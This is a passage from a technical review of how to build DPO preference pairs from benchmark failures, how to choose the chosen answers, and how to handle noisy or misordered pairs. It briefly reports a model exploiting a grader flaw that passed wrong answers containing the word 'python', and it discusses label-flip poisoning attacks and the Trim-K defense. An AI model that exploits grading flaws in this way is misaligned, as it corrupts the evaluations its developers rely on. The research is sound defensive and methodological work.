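A reverse pair makes a failed answer the chosen one by matching it with a new prompt that asks for it. Reversing a false answer would train the model to state falsehoods, so they excluded answers with factual, mathematical or logical errors, along with hallucinations, unsafe content, and incoherent or incomplete answers. For example, no honest prompt has "20% of $60 is $20" as its correct answer. This rules out most errors from mathematics and knowledge benchmarks and leaves mainly errors of form. In a count of 433 reverse pairs, which included some made with another model, 54% involved format or structure and only 4% involved content. In one of the content cases, the prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock,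 and the model wrote about the world's largest country. The answer could be reversed because it was true and a new prompt could ask for it.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the reverse pairs by checking how the trained models ranked the two answers for 146 failures kept out of training. With the original prompt, the model trained only on ordinary pairs ranked the correction first in 99.3% of cases. With the new prompt, where the failed answer should win, it ranked the answers correctly in 6.8%. The model trained on both kinds of pair was correct in 100% of cases with the original prompt and 62.3% with the new one. A repeat with new prompts from another model, Kimi-K2.6, showed a similar rise, from 9.3% to 61.6%. Human annotators who saw only the new prompts and the two answers agreed with the reversed order in 99% of 200 cases.

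These rankings use DPO's measure, which compares a model with its starting point. The 6.8% therefore means that ordinary training had pushed the failed answers down, relative to the corrections, in nearly all of the situations where the failed answers were right. With the reverse pairs, the average margin under the new prompts was close to zero, at 0.011, so these pairs seem to have prevented the damage more than they taught a new preference.

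The effect on actual answers was clearest in Multi-IF, a benchmark of conversations in eight languages where each turn adds instructions:

| Training | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.72 | 78.07 | 69.45 |
| Ordinary pairs | 87.21 | 75.78 | 66.14 |
| Ordinary pairs and shuffled reverse pairs | 87.57 | 77.44 | 68.32 |
| Ordinary pairs and reverse pairs | 87.93 | 79.15 | 70.48 |

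Ordinary pairs helped on the first turn and hurt on the next two, while the full set helped on all three. As a control, the shuffled version gives each reverse pair a prompt from a different pair. It recovered half of the 4.34-point difference on the third turn, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on matching prompts to answers. Some of the gains may be smaller than they first appear. On IFEval, another instruction-following test, the full set beat ordinary pairs by 2.9 points in the main run but by an average of 1.0 over three runs.

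Benchmarks of tool use are a more natural source of boundary failures, because a call with one wrong value is often the right call for another request. If the user asks for a flight on 5 May and the model books one for 3 May, only the date needs to change. Wang and colleagues rebuilt their data from calls that named the right function but gave a wrong value, using 342 ordinary pairs and 51 reverse pairs. Accuracy on complete calls was 86.9% with the reverse pairs and 86.0% without them. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the base model scored 49.7%. Training on ordinary pairs lowered this to 40.0%, and adding the reverse pairs raised it to 47.9%.

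## Where the chosen answer comes from

A benchmark supplies a correct answer to every question, which developers can use as the chosen answer, with the model's failed output as the rejected one. But this reference answer is often only a number or a letter, and it may look nothing like what the model would write. Developers can instead use a correct answer sampled from the same model, a corrected version of the failed output, or a stronger model's answer. The table shows each option for the question about 20 pens at $3 each with 20% off, where the model took off $20 instead of $12 and answered $40.

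| Source | Chosen answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "$48" | Differs from the failed output in length and style |
| Same model | Another worked solution, ending in $48 | Unavailable if the model never solves the question |
| Correction | The first two steps unchanged, then "20% of $60 is $12" and "$60 − $12 = $48" | Someone has to find and fix the mistake |
| Stronger model | A worked solution in the other model's style | Training may copy the style too |

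### Lowering the loss without learning the correction

Suppose the chosen answer is "$48" and the rejected answer is the four-step solution that ends in $40. The chosen answer is correct, but it is also shorter and shows no working, and training can lower the DPO loss by making the model favor any of these three traits.

Suppose the model gives a bare dollar amount once in 1,000 attempts and a worked solution the rest of the time. If training only raises the share of bare amounts to one half, the chosen answer, a bare amount, becomes 500 times as probable (a log-ratio of +6.2), and the rejected answer, a worked solution, becomes half as probable (−0.7). At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.69, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, even though the model is as likely as before to write that 20% of $60 is $20 when it shows its working.

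Training on answers without the working can also lower accuracy. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the word problems in GSM8K. It solved 5.8% of the test questions after training on final answers alone and 10.1% after training on its own worked solutions, although it had such solutions for only a quarter of the training questions.

DPO can greatly amplify a small difference in format between the chosen and rejected answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs whose chosen answer had three bold section headings and whose rejected answer had two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average after training was 6.1.

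A reference answer of normal length can still be a poor fit if the model would never have phrased it that way. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of chosen answers for teaching a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to refuse unsafe requests. People wrote one set, and the model wrote the other after an instruction in its system prompt induced it to refuse. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model gave their tokens low probabilities, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The model's own refusals had neither effect, so Li and colleagues adopted them. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

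Low probability may not be the whole explanation. In one example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal apologizes and invites another question, so it would fit any request. The model's own refusal declines to give steps for creating viruses. A model that learns the general refusal could easily start refusing harmless requests too.

### When the reference is good enough, and when it is worse

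Reference answers work better when the model already writes in the same style. In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to expand a doctor's spoken notes, such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1", into a full report. They first taught it the format through supervised fine-tuning on a set of about 21,500 notes and reports. The model then wrote a report for each set of notes, and a judge model scored the results from 1 to 5. Reports that scored below 3 for accuracy or completeness became the rejected answers, and the corresponding ground-truth reports became the chosen ones.

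This gave 1,804 pairs, many of them about rare diseases or ambiguous notes. For example, a doctor might mention an enlarged gallbladder, then gallstones, then "size 8.6 x 4.6". A physician knows that the measurement refers to the gallbladder, but the model may attach it to the stones.

On 1,311 real cases, training on the pairs raised the average accuracy score from 4.62 to 4.82 out of 5 and the completeness score from 4.78 to 4.82, as scored by GPT-4.1. Hao and colleagues didn't try supervised fine-tuning on the same 1,804 reference reports, so part of the gain could come from extra training on difficult cases.

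In translation, the reference is sometimes worse than the model's output. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared human translations from the FLORES-200 dataset with those of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, using two models that score translations without a reference. For translations into English, one scored ALMA's version higher than the human one in 73% of cases and the other in 60%. For translations out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

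In one example, Xu and colleagues call the English reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years," flawed because it doesn't spell out the name of the Provisional Electoral Council. But FLORES-200 consists of English sentences and their translations into other languages, so the "reference" is the original. It means that this was the fifth electoral council under Michel Martelly, who was president of Haiti. The Chinese translator seems to have misread it, and ALMA faithfully translated the misreading, writing that the council had selected Martelly for the fifth time. ALMA's version is still the better answer to the Chinese prompt, and a pair that rejected it would train the model to translate incorrectly. Errors of this kind may partly explain why references did worse when the target language was English.

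Xu and colleagues scored the reference translation alongside translations by ALMA and GPT-4. The highest-scoring of the three became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) describes similar pairs built from translations by ChatGPT, the translation service DeepL and human translators. Most of the chosen answers came from ChatGPT, and a significant portion of the human translations became rejected answers.

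The benefit of improving the chosen answers depended on the loss. For translations out of English, ordinary DPO on Xu and colleagues' pairs lowered ALMA's average on one scoring model from 82.66 to 82.07. Their own loss, which drops the frozen starting model and adds an SFT term for the chosen answer, raised it to 85.74. Because the same scoring models had been used to select the pairs, Xu and colleagues asked people to rate 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16.

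### From a bare answer to a full solution

When the reference answer is only a label or a number, the simplest approach is to sample the model until one of its solutions reaches that answer. If the model solves a question in 5% of attempts, 20 samples will include at least one correct solution 64% of the time. With this approach, both answers in the pair come from the same model, as in the Iterative RPO method, so they differ less in style.

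A sample can also reach the right answer by luck. On a question with five options, random guessing finds the correct letter within ten attempts 89% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, to get solutions to more questions. This produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and models trained on those answers did worse.

The alternative is to give the model the answer and ask for the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues introduced this in STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which works in rounds:

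1. The model sees a few worked examples and attempts every training question.
2. It tries the questions it failed again, this time with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint.
3. The developers keep the solutions that end in the correct answer and remove the hints, as if the model had solved every question unaided.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these solutions and use the result for the next round.

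STaR uses only supervised fine-tuning, but its second step also suits preference pairs. The chosen answer would be the hinted solution, which the model writes after seeing the correct answer, and the rejected answer would be its earlier failure. Hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K. Hinted solutions covered just 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, so GPT-J was apparently too weak to explain most of the answers even when it was given them.

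A model given a hint may invent a justification for the answer. Some of GPT-J's solutions on CommonsenseQA consisted only of the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the correct option had it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model's answer is fixed before the reasoning begins, which can happen even without a hint. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) covers cases caused by hints and recommends checking correctness separately from how strongly the known answer has shaped the reasoning.

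Wrong references make the model more likely to invent justifications. Suppose the benchmark wrongly gave $45 as the price of the pens. Without a hint, the model would rarely reach that number, so the question would probably produce no pair. With $45 as a hint, the model might invent a further $3 discount, and a grader that checks only the final answer would pass the solution. Developers tend to use hints on questions that the model fails repeatedly, and wrong references are more common among these questions, so someone should check the reference first. A second model can then check the steps of the hinted solution without seeing the answer key.

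### Questions the model never solves

If both answers must come from the model, a question it never solves produces no pair. More sampling helps only up to a point. If the model succeeds once per 1,000 attempts, 100 samples have a less than 10% chance of including a correct solution. The training data then consist of questions the model already sometimes solves and lack the hardest ones. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR without hints stopped improving once the model solved no new training questions.

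Pan and colleagues prove a stronger claim about DPO, that a training step doesn't change the probability of a good answer that could never appear in the pairs. This can't be exactly true of a real network, because all answers share the same parameters. Training on easier questions can help with harder ones. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiment, the model solved many 9- and 10-digit sums after training only on shorter ones.

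It therefore makes sense to set unsolved questions aside and retry them after a round of training. If the model still fails, and a review has found no error in the reference answer, a person or a stronger model can write the solution. Leaving the question out is probably better than pairing a bare "$48" with a long failed solution.

### Corrections and stronger models

A corrected answer keeps whatever was right in the failed output. If the correction of the pen solution repeats the first two steps word for word, the training signal starts at the mistake, as it does in a step-level pair. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a separate model polished the current model's output and the polished version became the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues had their model correct its own answers using a hint.

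The steps in a corrected answer need checking as well as the final answer. A careless corrector could leave the error "20% of $60 is $20" and change only the last line to $48, and most graders would accept the result.

The chosen answer can come from a stronger model, which can solve questions that the model in training can't. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used such answers in SPIN, a method from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. For 50,000 prompts from a chat dataset, they always used the dataset's answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. They describe the dataset answers as human-written, but OpenAI's models had produced the dialogues.

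In one pair, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The chosen answer states that the model has no current data and that buses were historically the most popular choice. The rejected answer gives exact percentages, which the model probably made up, for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of training, the model's answer no longer included percentages.

In each round, the latest model generated new rejected answers and also served as the frozen starting model. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and about 1 in the last two together. More supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset added less than one point.

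SPIN never checks whether the rejected answer is wrong. On a benchmark where the model is already 90% accurate, nine out of ten rejected answers would be correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits how good the model can become, because training converges only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's.

Pan and colleagues argue that this design is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. If the rejected answers are fresh samples from the model, their effects on the gradient cancel on average, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one:

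$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

In their test, DPO and supervised fine-tuning gave similar results, with AlpacaEval win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% and GSM8K scores of 79.7% and 79.5%, respectively. The argument depends on margins being small and on the rejected answers being updated as the model changes. Chen and colleagues trained twice on a fixed set of answers in each round, which may be why SPIN gained more than supervised fine-tuning did.

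The cancellation doesn't apply to benchmark pairs, because only failed outputs become rejected answers. The average over wrong answers alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is wrong}\big] = \nabla \log P_\pi(\text{wrong} \mid x)$$

The right side is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives a wrong answer. At the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight, the rejected answers therefore lower this probability, which supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers doesn't do directly.

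### How good the chosen answer has to be

Pan and colleagues found that the chosen answer matters more than the rejected one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before any preference training, on about 41,600 chat prompts, each with five answers that a reward model had ranked from best to worst. When they always rejected the worst answer, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved from the second-worst to the best. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one.

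The first of these comparisons also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Higher (less negative) scores are better:

| Pairs | Average score of chosen answer | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, better chosen answers | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Large gap, worse chosen answers | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Small gap, better chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
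| Small gap, worse chosen answers | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| Chosen answers from the first row, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Chosen answers from the third row, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

Better chosen answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed roughly the same, whereas widening the gap without changing the chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

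Geng and colleagues argue that the difference between the answers can be enough, even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. They started from the same model and used 271,000 prompts. A small model wrote every chosen answer and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer, and nobody checked which was better. The results are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the numbers in brackets are the small models' own averages:

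| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs, from much stronger models | | 63.0 |

Answers from weaker models can improve a model when used in preference pairs, even if training it to imitate them makes it worse. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO on pairs from weaker models raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 56.1.

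The reason is that mistakes both small models make appear on both sides of the pairs and largely cancel, leaving mostly what the larger one does better. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. There, the difference between a weak teacher and a weaker one points towards the truth, and under mild conditions it can improve a student that is already better than both teachers.

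The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, training on the second-worst answers as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, so weak chosen answers helped there too. Geng and colleagues found that quality matters when the chosen answers are much worse than the model's own, as with the 1.5B model. They also found that widening the quality gap between the two answers stops helping once it reaches about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past that point, widening them should make little difference, but the two studies scored quality differently, so their gaps can't be compared directly.

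Geng and colleagues saw little further gain from chosen answers better than the model's own, whereas Pan and colleagues' results kept improving with quality. Part of the disagreement may come from AlpacaEval, which scores chat answers using a judge model's preferences. On GSM8K, better chosen answers added only 0.7 points at the large gap and 2.8 at the small one. But AlpacaEval can't explain all of the disagreement, because Geng and colleagues' best weak pairs reached 36.1% there, close to Pan and colleagues' best result and above the 32.8% for Tülu 3's original pairs. The different prompts and the much larger number of pairs may also have contributed.

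Training on strong chosen answers can make a model worse if the rejected answers are also too good. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with those from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one, the trained model did worse than the starting model. They suspect that training made the model less likely to give good answers. This is less likely to happen with benchmark errors, because the rejected answer is the model's own confirmed mistake.

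Neither study built pairs from benchmark grades, but the answers in such pairs already differ in correctness, which matters most. The model's own correct solution is therefore a reasonable default for the chosen answer. A stronger model's solution is most useful when the model being trained has no correct solution, or when people will read the explanation as well as the result.

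## Noisy pairs and methods for limiting their effect

Some faulty pairs will get into the training data however carefully developers choose the answers, because reviewers miss errors and few projects can afford to have people check every pair. A different loss function or a filter can limit the effect of these pairs, but most such methods assume that the faults are random, which is often untrue of pairs made from benchmark errors.

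### Three kinds of faulty pair

A misordered pair has the better answer on the rejected side, usually because the reference answer is wrong.

In a tied pair, which usually comes from a false rejection, neither answer is better. The loss still falls as the margin grows, so the model learns from whatever difference there is between the answers. For *P*/(3√6) and √6*P*/18, which are equal, the only difference is how the fraction is written.

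Both answers can also be wrong, as in the magnetism question from the physics audit. Swapping them wouldn't help, since either order favors a wrong answer. Such a pair can still be useful if the chosen answer is less wrong than the rejected one, as with Geng and colleagues' pairs from two weak models. A pass/fail grader can't show which answer is less wrong.

### Why a misordered pair gains influence

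DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−*m*), where *m* is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. This weight shrinks as the model learns the recorded order. If the recorded order is wrong, *m* becomes negative as the model learns the correct order, and the weight grows.

Take ten pairs so alike that every update changes their margins equally, and suppose one of them is misordered:

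| Margin for the right order | Weight of each sound pair | Weight of the misordered pair | Its share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |

At a margin of about 2.2, the misordered pair's gradient cancels the combined gradient of the other nine, and the margin stops growing. Real pairs differ from one another more than the pairs in this example do, so a large model can learn the rule from the nine and memorize the tenth as an exception. The tenth pair's high weight encourages this memorization.

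Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate exactly how flipping a pair's labels changes its effect on training. Before the flip, the pair pushes the model towards the right order with weight σ(−*m*). Afterwards, it pushes the model the other way with weight σ(*m*). The two weights sum to one, so a flip makes a difference of one full unit of weight at every stage of training, even as a correctly labelled pair's own weight shrinks towards zero. In the log-linear models they analyze, where fixed features of an answer determine its probability, a flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout. In a neural network, the features change during training, but the weights still sum to one.

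### Random and systematic noise

Suppose a share ε of the pairs is misordered at random. The average push towards the right order is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

At the first step σ(−*m*) is 0.5, so flipping 10% of the pairs leaves 80% of the signal, flipping 30% leaves 40%, and flipping 50% leaves none. Below 50%, training still starts in the right direction, but it moves more slowly and stops at a smaller margin. Flipped pairs also have their own peculiarities, but they share few of them, so the effects mostly cancel.

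Noise is systematic when it depends on some feature of the question or the answer. Suppose a grader can't parse fractions, so in 5% of the pairs a correct fraction loses to the same number written as a decimal. The model learns to avoid fractions, because all of these pairs favor the decimal and hardly any others favor the fraction, even though 5% noise should be almost harmless by the calculation above. The model can also learn a false rule from misordered pairs if the wrong references share a cause, such as an out-of-date source.

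A hundred gradient shifts of equal size add up to about ten times the size of one shift if their directions are unrelated, but to a hundred times if they all have the same direction. A few percent of systematic noise can therefore do more harm than a much larger share of random flips.

### Two corrections for random flips

Both standard corrections use the loss for the recorded order, written here as *L*(*y*₊, *y*₋), and the loss for the reverse order, *L*(*y*₋, *y*₊). The conservative loss, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes under the name cDPO, mixes them in proportion to the flip rate:

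$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_+, y_-) + \varepsilon\,L(y_-, y_+)$$

The pair's weight becomes (1 − ε) − σ(*m*), which reaches zero when

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is about 2.2 for a flip rate of 10%, 1.4 for 20% and 0.8 for 30%. Above that value, the loss pushes the margin back down, so no pair, correctly ordered or not, can raise its own margin further.

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed the robust loss in 2024. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, restate it as

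$$L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_+, y_-) - \varepsilon\,L(y_-, y_+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign makes this loss unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean data. To see why, write *A* for the loss in the true order and *B* for the loss in the reverse order. With probability 1 − ε the recorded order is true and the numerator is (1 − ε)*A* − ε*B*. With probability ε the order is flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)*B* − ε*A*. On average, the *B* terms cancel and the *A* terms leave

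$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,A = A$$

The robust loss weights each pair by σ(−*m*) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is the DPO weight plus a constant. At a flip rate of 10%, the constant is 0.125.

The ten similar pairs show the difference. Suppose the margin for the right order has reached 2, one pair is misordered, and ε is correctly set to 0.1:

| Loss | Push from each sound pair | Opposing push from the misordered pair | Net push towards the right order |
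|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, if all ten pairs were sound | 0.119 | none | 1.19 |
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.19 |
| Conservative | 0.019 | 0.781 | −0.61 |
| Robust | 0.244 | 1.006 | 1.19 |

The robust loss restores the push that clean data would give. The conservative loss reverses it, because the data already mix the two orders nine to one and the loss mixes them again in the same ratio. The combined proportions are 82% and 18%, so the margin settles at about 1.5. The conservative loss therefore only limits how strongly the model can learn any one pair, without undoing the noise.

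At a 10% flip rate, the robust loss never gives a pair a weight below 0.125, even if the model has already learned it, and the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Updates from correct and misordered pairs also cancel only when the pairs affect one another. If the model can tell a misordered pair from the rest, the robust loss keeps pushing that pair's margin in the wrong direction without limit. At a 40% flip rate, the lower bound on the weight rises to 2, four times the weight that DPO gives a pair at the first step, so a good result depends on large opposing updates canceling out.

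The order of the answers in the robust loss is worth checking when implementing it, because the second term should swap the chosen and rejected answers. When Shashidhar and colleagues adapt the loss to answers scored segment by segment, their formula uses the same loss in both terms, which reduces it to the uncorrected loss.

### What the corrections assume

Both losses need a known flip rate that is the same for every pair, and both assume that each pair has a correct order. Pairs made from benchmark errors meet none of these conditions. The share of faulty pairs depends on the grader, the type of question and the model's accuracy.

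Suppose a developer uses the robust loss with ε set to 0.1 for the whole dataset. If a group of questions has no flipped pairs, the correction keeps widening the margin after DPO would have nearly stopped. If 30% of a group's pairs are flipped, the margin stops growing at 1.1. If every reference answer in a group is wrong for the same reason, the extra 0.125 in gradient weight applies only to misordered pairs, so the model learns the false rule faster than it would with DPO.

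Tied pairs have no flipped label to correct. On these pairs, the robust loss trains the model more strongly on whatever superficial difference separates the answers, while the conservative loss at least caps the margin. The conservative loss is therefore safer if most of the faults are false rejections.

A developer could estimate a separate rate of misordered pairs for each type of question. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen pairs are misordered, the estimated rate is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. But even an accurate rate may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a reinforcement learning experiment where the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. A correction that used the true noise rates failed, and only rechecking the labels helped.

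### Experiments with flipped labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports how noise affected win rates on two tasks. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained models still won more than half of their comparisons at 45% noise, but less than half at 50%. This fits the calculation above, in which the signal disappears at 50%, and suggests that training can make up for a weak signal until very little is left.

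The three types of noise in that study did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, so the study concludes that the rate matters and the type doesn't. Gupta and Joshi reach the opposite conclusion for reinforcement learning. Both conclusions can be right, because the type of noise should matter mainly when the flips follow a pattern that the model can learn.

The conservative loss did badly in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. The experiments used soft labels, with a separate probability *p* for each pair in place of a shared 1 − ε. The study also introduced a geometric loss, which multiplies the margin by 2*p* − 1:

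$$L_{\text{geo}} = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

At the first step, the geometric loss gives a pair the same weight as the conservative loss does for the same *p* and β. Later, the conservative loss stops widening the margin between the two answers once it reaches a fixed value, and for a 50% label it returns them to their starting ratio. The geometric loss never narrows the margin, and it gives a 50% pair no weight.

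The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a movie. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels. It also judged how often the trained model's plans beat PaLM 2-L's own:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative loss | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
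| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Before any preference training, the win rate was 47.7%. The geometric loss had the highest win rate at every noise level, but it wasn't more robust to noise than plain DPO. As the share of flipped pairs rose from zero to 30%, plain DPO lost 3.6 points, the geometric loss lost 4.4 and the conservative loss lost 5.3. Most of the conservative loss's deficit was already present with no added noise.

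According to the study, this happens because predicting preferences well and writing good answers are different goals. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the data had a peak in a region of low reward. The conservative loss matched the preference probabilities accurately but left the most likely action at that peak, while DPO and the geometric loss moved towards high rewards. The conservative loss was also the best of the three on average at predicting which of two plans the labeler preferred, but it produced the worst plans. Good ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked.

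These results are only partial evidence against a conservative loss with a small fixed ε. Many labels in the experiment lay between 0.7 and 0.9, which stops the margin from growing past a value between 0.8 and 2.2. Each setting was also run only once. When the training data combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the conservative loss beat DPO by one to two points.

### Deliberate flips

An attacker who flips labels creates an extreme form of systematic noise. In the attacks that Yang and colleagues consider, the attacker can swap the answers in up to *K* pairs and picks the ones that move the model towards a chosen target. Nobody attacks a typical benchmark this way, but a grader that keeps making the same kind of mistake can have a similar effect because its errors also push the model in one direction.

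The Trim-K defense relies on the fact that flipping the label of a given pair shifts the gradient by a constant amount. The size of the shift depends on how far apart the two answers' features are, and that distance is the same whichever answer is recorded as better. A developer can therefore rank the pairs before training by how much damage a flip would do, without knowing which ones are flipped, and remove the top *K*. A softer version keeps these pairs but lowers their weight.

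Trimming also removes sound pairs, which changes the result even without an attack. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the gradient is at most proportional to the share of pairs removed. In their experiments on three public preference datasets, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the high-impact pairs. For benchmark errors, the method would favor pairs with similar answers, as Huang and Goyal's DCRM measure does, but it can't separate false rejections from real mistakes.

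### How noisy public datasets are

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked five public DPO datasets with a reward model. In four of them, TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of the pairs. It disagreed with the labels far less often in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected answers are programs with deliberately inserted bugs, so the right order was known from the start.

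A contradiction doesn't prove that a pair is misordered, because reward models make mistakes and many of the pairs hold two answers of nearly equal quality. Some UltraFeedback pairs even have the same original score for both answers, so their recorded order is arbitrary. The 20% to 30% is better understood as the share of pairs whose order is doubtful. Models trained on these datasets still improved on average in most cases, which is consistent with the flip experiments.

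### Noise when a model learns from grades directly

Reinforcement learning from graded answers uses the same kind of grader without fixed pairs. The model samples several answers to a question, the grader passes or fails each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Let *r* again be the rate at which the grader fails correct answers and *s* the rate at which it passes wrong ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *r*, and a wrong one earns *s*. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal is proportional to the difference:

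$$J = 1 - r - s$$

With the MATH-500 error rates given earlier, *J* is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge model. When both error rates equal ε, *J* is 1 − 2ε, and random flips at rate ε weaken DPO at the first step by the same factor.

Some models can learn even when many of the grades are wrong. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the researchers inverted the grades for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean grades. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the grades were inverted.

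Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted all of a question's test results with a set probability. Without noise, the average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 late in training, where 1 means passing every test. The score fell by less than one point at noise rates up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 points at 30%, then dropped sharply from 40% on. The intervals are wide, and at 20% noise the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

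The grouping of errors also affected the final score. At a noise rate of 10%, inverting the results for all answers to a question together gave a score of 0.883, almost the same as the 0.884 without noise. Inverting them for individual answers gave 0.863, and flipping single test results gave 0.852. When every answer to a question is inverted, the whole comparison changes sign, and other questions and later attempts outweigh it. Errors in individual answers change the order of answers within a group. These comparisons rest on only two to six runs each.

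Errors from real graders harmed training more than random noise did. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's grades kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. Gupta and Joshi describe an artificial flaw that made a grader pass wrong answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit the flaw, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader.

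### Why fixed pairs may tolerate less noise

Plesner and colleagues drew the noise afresh each time a question came up. If a question comes up five times with 20% noise, most of its grades will be inverted in only about 6% of cases. But if 20% of a fixed set of pairs are misordered, those pairs are wrong on all five passes. Wrong reference answers and notation that the grader can't parse cause permanent errors of this kind.

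Selecting only failed outputs makes the difference larger. Reinforcement learning uses passes as well as failures, so a grader with 5% false rejections and 2% false acceptances keeps 93% of the signal whatever the model's accuracy. Among failures alone, the same grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the data, and that share grows as the model improves.

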